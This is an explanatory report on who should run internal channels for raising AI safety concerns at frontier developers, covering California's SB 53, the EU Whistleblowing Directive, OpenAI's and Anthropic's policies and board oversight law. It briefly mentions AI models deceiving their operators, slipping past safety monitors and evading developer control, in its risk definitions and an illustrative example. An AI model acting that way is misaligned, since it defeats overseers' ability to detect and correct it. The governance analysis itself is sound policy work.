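# Who should own the internal channel for raising AI safety concerns

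## What an internal reporting channel is and what it means to own it

An internal reporting channel is a formal way for staff to raise a concern within their own organisation without going through the normal management line. Banks, hospitals and airlines have run such channels for years, mostly as hotlines or web forms for reporting fraud, harassment or unsafe work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are newer to them. Their staff may also want to report concerns that fraud hotlines never had to handle, such as a suspicion that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. California has required the largest developers to provide a channel since January 2026, and Illinois and Connecticut will do so from January 2027.

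Legislators have mostly left open who should run the channel. The main candidates are the company's own management, usually through a compliance or safety team; the board of directors; an ombudsperson (a neutral person outside the management line who hears concerns in confidence); an outside operator such as a law firm or hotline vendor; and a public regulator. Under any of them, staff may not trust the channel enough to use it, reports may go uninvestigated, the people who make them may suffer for it, or concerns may reach someone with the power to act only after the company has released the model to customers.

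### Five tasks

A report sets off five tasks, and the owner of a channel is whoever controls one or more of them.

- Receiving: taking in the report, and so learning what it contains and perhaps who sent it.
- Sorting: working out what kind of concern it is, how urgent it is and who should see it next.
- Investigating: gathering documents, test results and accounts from colleagues to find out whether the concern is sound.
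- Deciding: choosing what the company will do, which may be nothing.
- Answering: telling the reporter what happened and why.

Each task has different requirements. The person who receives a concern must be able to keep a secret. The person who sorts concerns needs enough technical knowledge to see that a complaint about "rushed evals" (evaluations, or tests that developers run on their models) may concern a weapons risk and should not be filed as a workload grievance. The investigator needs access to the model and its test logs. The person who decides what to do needs authority, which at a frontier developer can include the authority to delay a very valuable release. The person who replies to the employee needs only to be reliable, but that matters because an employee who hears nothing will probably assume that nobody did anything.

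Because the requirements differ, a company can give the tasks to different parties. The EU Whistleblowing Directive (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) already allows this. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports, but each company must still keep the reporter's identity confidential, give feedback and address the reported problem. Under the directive, the person who follows up on a report "may be" the one who received it, so it can also be someone else. A frontier developer could have an outside vendor receive reports, a safety team investigate them and a board committee decide, with the vendor passing the answer back to the reporter.

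### Rule breaches and safety judgements

Concerns about AI models come in two kinds, which require very different things of the channel's owner. A rule breach is a concern that someone has broken a law, a company policy or the developer's safety framework. The framework is the developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. For example, a framework might commit the company to having outside experts test every new model before release, and the company might release one without that testing. If an employee reports this, an investigator can check the report against the framework's text. In California, the employee is also reporting a violation of the law, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide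 for staff at AI companies, lists violations of a published safety policy as an example of what they can report.

A safety judgement is a concern that a decision is dangerous even though no rule has clearly been broken. Suppose the company relies on an automated monitor to catch a model that tries to deceive its operators, and an engineer who has read the results thinks the monitor misses too much. The engineer may be right or too cautious, but can't point to a broken rule because the framework requires a monitor without setting a minimum catch rate.

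Ordinary misconduct procedures handle the second kind badly. An investigator establishes what happened, compares it with a rule, identifies who was responsible and closes the case as proved or not proved. The Directive defines follow-up similarly, as checking whether a report's allegations are accurate and, where necessary, dealing with the breach. In the monitor case, everyone may agree on the facts but disagree about how much confidence the test results justify. The answer may be a probability, which an employment lawyer or human resources investigator is seldom equipped to give. The useful remedy is a better test or a delay, and both lose most of their value once the model is released. A misconduct investigator could also correctly find no violation and close the case while the danger remained.

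LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that novel AI risks often involve no clear legal violation, so a law that protects only reports of violations doesn't protect people who report those risks. Whether a concern is about a broken rule or a matter of judgement also depends on how the company drafts its framework. A weak test breaks the rules if the framework specifies how hard evaluators must push a model before they trust a low score, but it is a matter of judgement if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing.

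### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its requirement for an internal reporting channel is in section 1107.1(e) of the state's Labor Code. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both tests, though most of the year's new models came out after that count.

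Such a company must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can disclose information anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a violation of the act's transparency rules, which include the duty to follow the framework, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a broken rule, so some safety judgements qualify, but the bar is high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading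 its developer's or user's control. LawAI expects this threshold to deter people from reporting, because the harm from a novel risk is hard to estimate in advance.

After receiving a report, the company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. Because the reporter can be anonymous, this in practice requires two-way anonymous reporting, which lets the investigator and reporter exchange messages without revealing the reporter's identity. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

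That exception is narrow. It applies only to the quarterly circulation of reports, not to who receives or investigates them. Read literally, it removes the duty to show the report to the accused executive but does not forbid anyone from doing so. It also requires an allegation of wrongdoing, which an employee raising a safety judgement may have no reason to make.

It is also unclear which employees the act covers. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act lists four kinds of incident, including loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) that causes death, injury or property damage. LawAI notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the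 part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide between the two. The act does not cover contractors, although developers often use them to probe models for dangerous behaviour.

The act contains almost nothing about ownership of the channel. Legislators did not define "reasonable", and LawAI points out that the channel could belong to the in-house legal team, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act sets no confidentiality procedure for the channel and does not expressly bar a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but the section banning retaliation, meaning harm done to someone at work because they raised a concern, covers only those with "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone could therefore use the channel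 properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section.

### What the EU Directive requires

The Directive applies to companies with 50 or more workers in any industry, and it specifies more than SB 53 does about who may do which task. Article 8 lets a company have a designated person or department run its channel, or hand it to a third party, who must meet the same safeguards. Article 9 requires the company to designate "an impartial person or department" to follow up reports, stay in touch with the reporter and give feedback. The channel must protect the identity of the reporter and of anyone the report mentions, and unauthorised staff must not have access to it.

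The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Feedback means information about the action taken or planned and the grounds for it, so a company can meet the second deadline by explaining what it plans to do and why. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

The Directive's only real constraint on who owns the channel is impartiality, and Article 9 contains no test for it. Under the preamble, the owner in a smaller firm could be anyone from a compliance or human resources officer to a finance chief or board member, as long as the arrangement secures independence and avoids conflicts of interest. The Directive also concerns "breaches", so it may not cover a pure safety judgement.

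Kodama and Chen write that from August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have enforceable protection under the Directive when they report on matters within the EU's AI Act. They also write that developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have committed to maintaining channels for concerns and to letting staff challenge decisions about risk. The second commitment addresses safety judgements more directly than anything in the Directive.

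### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York adds no duty to provide a channel. The original version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, had a section protecting employees from retaliation, but the amended version of March 2026 dropped it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The closest provision in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer's framework to describe its "internal governance practices". The state's new AI office can make further rules, so it could conceivably require a channel.

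Illinois does add a channel duty. Section 20(e) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* repeats California's almost word for word, including the monthly updates and the exception for accused officers. The two texts do not support the claim in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that these provisions go beyond California's. The firm gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for the channel and January 1, 2028 for the framework duty. For the first year, then, Illinois staff will have a channel for reporting breaches of the act, but the act's framework duty will not yet apply.

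The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) differs more. It requires companies to have a channel by January 1, 2027, but they need only give the reporter "reasonable" updates, and the channel covers only catastrophic risk. A model that evades control doesn't count as such a risk unless it also helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or commits a serious crime. Connecticut is stricter than California in one respect, because a company may not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

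### An invented case

In this invented case, an evaluator at a large frontier developer in California tests how much new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's latest model scored low. The evaluator thinks the test was too weak to support that result, because the testers gave the model few attempts and none of the software tools a real user would have. The framework requires a biological test before release but does not specify how demanding it must be. Release is twelve days away. Her manager has listened to her concern and disagrees. The executive who would receive her report has already approved the release.

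Her concern is a safety judgement, and it is unclear whether the law covers it. Her job almost certainly makes her a covered employee under SB 53, and the act lists help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk. But she has no evidence that the model is dangerous, only a reason to doubt the evidence that it is safe. Whether that "indicates" a specific and substantial danger is open to argument.

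If the company accepts her report, the deadlines do little to help her. California's first monthly update could arrive more than two weeks after the release, and the quarterly report to directors even later. She says the executive relied on a poor test but doesn't allege wrongdoing, so the exception for accused officers does not apply. The European rules, if they applied, would help her somewhat. Someone other than the executive should follow up the report, because an executive who had approved the release would be hard to describe as impartial. But the company could take seven of the twelve days before the release to acknowledge the report, and would then have three months to tell her what it had done.

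## The case for management: compliance teams and safety officers

At the frontier developers that have disclosed how their channels work, managers do most of the work of handling reports. OpenAI uses a compliance team, which ordinarily makes sure the company follows the law and its own policies. Anthropic uses a senior safety executive who also approves the release of models. Directors usually hear about a report later, in a summary or after managers have judged it serious. The companies partly inherited this arrangement from other industries, but some of the reasons for it are specific to AI.

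### The argument for insiders

A concern about a model is hard to judge without a lot of background. If an employee reports that a test of weapons knowledge was too weak, whoever looks into it needs to know which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they gave it, whether they had trained away its refusals, and which safeguards will be in place when people use the finished model. A colleague on the safety team already knows most of this and can probably find out the rest in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives a similar reason for wanting staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, describing resolving them as potentially "a high context endeavor".

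Much of the background is also secret, sometimes even from other employees. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, at least 200 employees receive the full text of its risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. Until July 2026 the company had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but it restricted access because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. An ombudsperson or law firm would need the same access before investigating anything, while a safety executive already has it.

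Insiders can also act on what they find. An executive with authority over releases can read a report in the morning, have the test rerun overnight and postpone the launch the next day. An outside operator would need somebody at the company to agree to each step. Directors have the authority, but they don't work at the company full time and someone would have to brief them first.

A safety concern is usually a disagreement between colleagues and need not involve any wrongdoing. If the only way to pursue it is a formal complaint, the engineer has to act like an accuser and the executive like a defendant. A manager can settle many such disagreements by agreeing to one more test.

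It is hard to know how well this works in practice, because no frontier developer publishes figures on what its channel receives and what happens next. Anthropic (2026) provides a little evidence in its framework's change log, which describes a review of the first year under the policy. Managers found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Few people outside the company could have spotted that. But the company also decided for itself that the flaw posed minimal risk, and an insider could reach the same conclusion just to protect a launch.

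### How the policies became public

Outsiders can examine these arrangements largely because of a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024 it became public that the company required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise it) if they wanted to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The Information reports that whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign the agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

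Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts a second row in July, when insiders said that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. The company denied this. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal reporting policy. The three-page document routed reports through the legal team.

Other companies were slower. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, began a campaign called Publish Your Policies with more than 35 signatories. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argued that employees naturally try internal channels first, so everyone loses when those channels fail. One company, which AIWI has not named, replied with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published a policy in December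 2025, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company as the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal.

AIWI wants companies to go further and publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation. Anthropic has informally given METR, an organisation that tests AI models, some information about how its channel is used, but has not committed to publishing such information regularly. For now, readers who know how a channel should work still can't check whether it works that way.

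### OpenAI: a compliance team and a separate review

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page document with a thirteen-page one. Its compliance team now manages the Integrity Line, which allows two-way anonymous reporting. The next steps depend on whether the team treats a report as misconduct or as an "AI Safety Concern".

The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, usually from compliance, employee relations or security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and determines whether anyone broke a law or policy, then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. The reporter should get an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, the team may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

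Safety concerns go through a review that, in OpenAI's words, "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance staff discuss the concern with subject experts to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. If so, they can leave the decision alone. Otherwise they may take the matter to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on safety decisions) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. They tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over. The policy sets no deadline for these steps, and the conflict check and the 30-day update appear only in the misconduct procedure.

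The phrase about formal investigations need not be read as an excuse for doing less, because a misconduct inquiry is poorly suited to a safety judgement. A review of who decided, and on what information, is more suitable, and compliance staff can carry it out without being experts in biology or machine learning. But a well-informed group of the right people can still make a dangerous decision, and the review would give compliance staff no clear reason to object. OpenAI prepares employees for that outcome by asking those who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and by telling them that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

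OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an example of a safety concern, and it counts breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if they are intentional or also break the law. A report that a team forgot a required test might therefore be sorted into a review when an investigation would make more sense. If the lapse also violates California's law, the report should move back to the misconduct track, but the policy leaves compliance staff to work that out.

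AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy, and judged that the revision wholly or partly met eight, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the larger role for compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. It also noted that the policy opens the anonymous channel to all staff, a wider group than California's law clearly covers. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was under way before the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much outside criticism influenced it.

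The remaining gaps mostly concern ownership. AIWI found nothing to show whether the compliance team is independent of the legal department, human resources and the executives. It also found no way to appeal, and no right for a dissatisfied employee to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors or the separate handling of reports about senior leaders that AIWI looked for under California's law. AIWI acknowledges that the company may do these things anyway, but an employee deciding whether to report has only the policy to rely on.

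### Anthropic: the officer who approves releases

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A wider, unpublished internal policy deals with violations of law and other company rules. Under the December 2025 version of the published policy, staff could report anonymously through software from NAVEX, and reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer went to the company's president.

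Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and posted it in March. The revision added more ways to report and a route for informal questions, so an engineer who isn't sure whether something is a breach can ask before accusing anyone.

Under the framework, last revised in July 2026, staff can choose among several recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct the problems it substantiates and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, substantiated or not. The company must also promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

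Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the framework's main procedures, but the reviewers don't assess whether its decisions were good.

When a company loosens its safety rules, some concerns that would have been reports of a breach become judgements about safety, and a channel for breaches no longer covers them. Anthropic has loosened its rules in this way. Before February 2026 its framework committed the company to bring the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the current version, many of those standards are recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. An employee who thinks a model falls short of a recommendation may be right and still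 have no breach to report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a similar weakening across the largest developers.

Anthropic has another route for safety judgements. Before approving a risk report, it asks staff to criticise the methods and analysis. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and, after they approve the report, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. A dissenting engineer's view can therefore reach directors without anyone alleging a breach, but normally only after the two executives have decided. The board and the trust must approve a risk report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

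Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have serious doubts about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. These are largely safety judgements, and they reached a journalist. The sources may also have raised them internally. Going to the press doesn't prove that a channel failed, but it suggests that some of them didn't expect an internal report to be enough.

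### What other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compares companies' reporting policies in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU Directive. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave zero wherever it had no information. The table compares the average scores with the institute's scores from Winter 2025.

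| Developer | What it has published | Who runs or oversees the channel | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on framework breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer and other recipients | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Board or audit committee, compliance and legal, human resources | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance | 4.8 | 5.4 |
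| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | AI safety protocol still in development | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Compliance and legal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | Compliance officer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Short statement that a policy exists | Not disclosed | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | Nothing found | Not disclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If its survey answers are accurate, Google DeepMind has the strongest version of management ownership. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 survey, the company reported that its reporting function has its own AI experts and a budget to hire outside ones without management's approval. It also said that reports receive a final outcome within 90 days and that staff have a right to go to regulators if it misses its deadlines. It told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed. But it has not published the internal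 policies behind these answers, and the institute still gave it 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months.

Meta is writing a protocol for breaches of its safety framework and for catastrophic dangers. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This puts concerns before people who can act on them, but one of those people leads the work the concerns are about. Meta's higher score is probably due in part to better disclosure, since it answered the survey in the summer but not in the winter. xAI reported in the winter that its policy set no deadlines and covered only violations of law, which would exclude most safety judgements.

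The averages are a rough guide to how much a company has written down, and small differences between the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It gave Anthropic 0 for a separate channel for reports about executives, although Anthropic's framework provides a board recipient for reports about the officer. OpenAI got full marks for its deadlines, which apply only to misconduct.

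The companies' shared weaknesses are the more useful finding. OpenAI and Meta scored 3, Anthropic 5 and Google 8 on whether an impartial person or department receives reports. Only Google got any credit for an appeals process. Every company scored 0 both for measuring whether its channel works and for watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation.

### Whom the compliance team serves

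Critics of management ownership first object that a company's lawyers have a duty to the company, and that the same team that hears an employee's concern may later defend the company against that employee. Transformer raised this problem with OpenAI's 2024 policy, and AIWI listed it among the seven faults most likely to deter well-informed staff. AIWI also cites the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, particularly those that legal departments run.

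OpenAI's revision partly addresses this. Compliance staff now coordinate the reviews, and they have more reason than lawyers to want problems on record early, because finding them is their job. The company also told the Future of Life Institute that its reporting function can open investigations without management's approval, including into senior managers, and can hire outside experts. Anthropic and Meta gave the same answer. But OpenAI does not class safety reviews as investigations, so it is unclear whether that independence extends to them. In the appendix for EU staff, OpenAI names compliance as the "impartial function" that the Directive requires, but AIWI could not find the governance details that would show whether the team is impartial.

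Dependence on the company is a more likely problem for a compliance officer than bad faith. The officer works for the same executives as everyone else, often holds the same kind of equity, and has to rely on internal experts to judge whether a technical concern is sound. Those experts may have designed the test that the concern is about. If three of them said the test was fine, an honest officer could reasonably close the case.

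The company's double role also makes its decisions hard for outsiders to trust. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, for what it called sexual discrimination. She denies the allegation, and OpenAI denies any link to the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether the firing was retaliation, and that coworkers will draw their own conclusions. In October, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch leads AIWI, which had praised OpenAI's revised policy in January.

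Outside auditors may soon provide a partial check on how managers handle concerns. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026. If the auditors can read closed reports, they could see how often managers dismissed a concern that later proved sound. Such an audit would come too late for any single release, but managers who expected one would have a reason to take more care.

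### Judging one's own decision

Anthropic's arrangement creates a sharper conflict of interest. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the framework, and receives reports that the company has violated it. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A report that an assessment was inadequate may therefore go to someone who has already approved that assessment and can dismiss the report by interpreting the requirements generously.

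Anthropic's defenders could reply that the officer who approves a decision should also receive concerns about it. The officer most needs to know that an approval rested on bad evidence, and can withdraw it without persuading anybody except perhaps the chief executive. A recipient with no part in the decision would be more neutral but would have to bring the concern to the officer anyway. This argument is good when the officer has missed something, but much weaker when the officer has already considered the point and rejected it, because accepting the concern would then mean admitting a mistake on a decision worth a great deal of money.

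Some of the safeguards help more than others. Reporting to an executive outside the officer's reporting line avoids the most direct conflict, but that executive may still answer to the chief executive, who shares the decision. Reporting to a board member improves on the December 2025 rule, which sent reports about the officer to the president. However, the framework does not require the board member to come from outside management, and it does not expressly bar the officer from seeing the report. The board route also applies only where the report "concerns the conduct of the RSO". It is unclear whether that includes a complaint about a weak test that the officer accepted. A cautious company would assume it does, but a less cautious one could decide otherwise.

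### The invented case under the two designs

The evaluator from the invented case has twelve days before the release of a model whose biological test she considers too weak. If her employer used OpenAI's design, her report would go to compliance rather than to the executive who approved the release, which is already better than her starting position. She could leave her name off the report, but she might still be identified because few people know enough about the test to have written it.

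The outcome would then depend on what the executive knew. If nobody had told the executive that the testers gave the model few attempts and no software tools, compliance staff could conclude that the executive had too little information and take the decision to the Safety Advisory Group, which might well recommend a stronger test. A few days could be enough. But if the executive had read about those limits and approved the release anyway, the right person had made an informed decision, and compliance staff could properly close the review. Her actual complaint, that the decision was wrong, would get no independent answer unless compliance staff chose to escalate it.

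Anthropic's design could give her the fastest result. If the executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer and finds her argument convincing, the company could begin a new test the same day. If not, she could take it to another executive, but she would first have to show that a weak test breaches a framework that doesn't specify how strong the test must be. She might rely on Anthropic's promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but the officer is responsible for interpreting that phrase. Since she accuses nobody of misconduct, the company might not send her report to a board member. The directors could first learn of it from a quarterly update, weeks after the release.

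## The case for the board of directors

At OpenAI and Anthropic, managers largely decide whether directors hear about a safety concern before a release. A board-run hotline would send reports straight to directors, or to a committee of them, instead of through management. The case for it is that directors can overrule any executive and need information that executives have reasons to hold back.

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they are the only people inside the company who can postpone a release that every manager wants to go ahead. But Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors rely on executives for information, and executives may tell the board only what it wants to hear. Even an honest executive who has spent months preparing a launch will probably put the reassuring test results on the first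 slide and the doubts about them in an appendix. A direct line from staff gives directors another account to compare with the one from executives.

Directors are also better placed than a compliance officer to handle a complaint about a senior executive, because the officer depends on executives. A director who isn't an executive has less to fear from the chief executive, although the two may be friends or longtime colleagues.

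### The model from accounting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the boards of listed companies in the United States responsible for a similar channel for accounting complaints. Congress passed it after senior executives at Enron and WorldCom had falsified the accounts. An employee who reported such a fraud to management might well have been reporting it to the people responsible.

As the law firm Simpson Thacher explains, section 301 of the act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to bar stock exchanges from listing any company whose audit committee does not meet certain standards. The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor. All its members must be independent, which broadly means that the company pays them only for their work as directors, though they can still own its shares.

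The committee must establish procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. It must also let employees submit concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously (quoted in Journal of Accountancy, 2010).

Section 301 makes the committee responsible for the procedures but does not require directors to carry out each task themselves. The law firm Perkins Coie advises companies to decide which people or departments will administer the procedures, get the committee's approval, and hire an outside provider for anonymous complaints if they need one. The compliance department can therefore end up running a hotline that formally belongs to the board. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) observed that neither the act nor the rules specify what the committee must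 do with a complaint once it has one.

For an AI developer, the larger gap is that section 301 covers a complaint that the company overstated its revenue but not a complaint that it tested a model too weakly. Section 806 of the same act bans listed companies from retaliating against employees who report securities fraud, and lets those employees sue. An employee who believes the company lied to investors about its safety testing might be able to use section 806, but one who thinks an honestly described test was inadequate almost certainly could not.

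Going public therefore has only a limited effect on how staff can raise safety concerns. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have followed these rules for years, and any developer that lists its shares on a US exchange must give staff a confidential route to independent directors for accounting concerns. Extending that route to model safety would add little expense, because the committee, the software and the habit of reading complaints would already exist. But no listing rule requires this, and an audit committee chosen for its knowledge of accounts may be poorly equipped to understand the reports.

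### Oversight in Delaware law

Directors have a further reason to want safety reports if their company is incorporated in Delaware, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. They also breach it if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. If the company goes public, more people could bring such a suit, because anyone can buy a share.

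The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the doctrine to product safety in September 2021, in a case about the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, and that management had no set procedure for reporting on it. Executives chose what to tell directors about safety, and employees had no way to take safety concerns to the board. The judge refused the directors' request to dismiss the case.

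According to *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, the shareholders had shown a substantial likelihood that most of the directors were liable on all but one of the claims. The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling among recent cases in which the court has found, after a product-safety disaster, that independent directors may be personally liable to shareholders.

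Boeing's directors were never found liable. The ruling only let the case continue, on allegations that the judge had to treat as true, and the parties then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. A director's own savings are therefore at less risk than the phrase "personal liability" suggests, although most directors would probably still want to avoid having lawyers read their emails and minutes to find out when they last discussed safety.

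A frontier developer's board takes a legal risk if it leaves safety reporting to management's discretion. DeMott (2021) argues in *Whistleblowers* that company law itself should formally protect people who report concerns internally, because their reports give directors information they need for their oversight duties.

The doctrine is easy to satisfy, though. Directors have to make a good-faith effort, and a safety committee that meets regularly and receives reports probably satisfies the first part of the duty even if the reports are poor. Delaware courts are also much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring violations of the law than for taking a business risk that turned out badly. So if directors read an engineer's argument that a safety test was too weak, discussed it and approved the release anyway, a court would be very unlikely to punish them.

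Ignoring the report altogether would be more dangerous for directors, since the report could later serve as proof that they were warned. The doctrine therefore gives any director who receives a report a personal reason to make sure that somebody answers it, which is perhaps its most useful contribution to a board-run hotline.

### How directors respond to allegations

It would help to know what directors do with the reports they receive, especially anonymous ones, but the study that seemed to answer this most directly is worthless as evidence. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members assessed an allegation that executives had manipulated the company's financial reports. The allegation was either anonymous or from a named source, and it posed either a high or a low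 threat to the committee member's own reputation. Members supposedly found the anonymous allegation less credible and spent less on investigating it, about $24,000 compared with $40,000 for a named one, according to strategy+business' *The Problem with Anonymous Whistle-Blowing*.

The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton had generated the data and, when asked, did not provide evidence that they were valid. His university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. Rose, his co-author, asked for the retraction. The result could still be true, but the experiment gives no reason to believe it.

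Norman, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Allegation Sources and Consequences*, ran two experiments with corporate directors. Some allegations could have forced the company to publicly correct accounts it had already issued, while others could have led only to a less embarrassing adjustment. Directors found the more damaging allegations less credible, which looks like wishful thinking, yet they put more resources into investigating them. They also pursued rigorous investigations even when doing so created significant personal threats.

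These results are mildly encouraging for a board-run hotline. A director who approved a safety framework may be reluctant to believe that it failed but could still pay someone to check. The experiments have limits, since directors in a study don't have to face a chief executive who is angry about their decisions. The allegations also concerned accounting, where directors can rely on established standards and a large profession of auditors.

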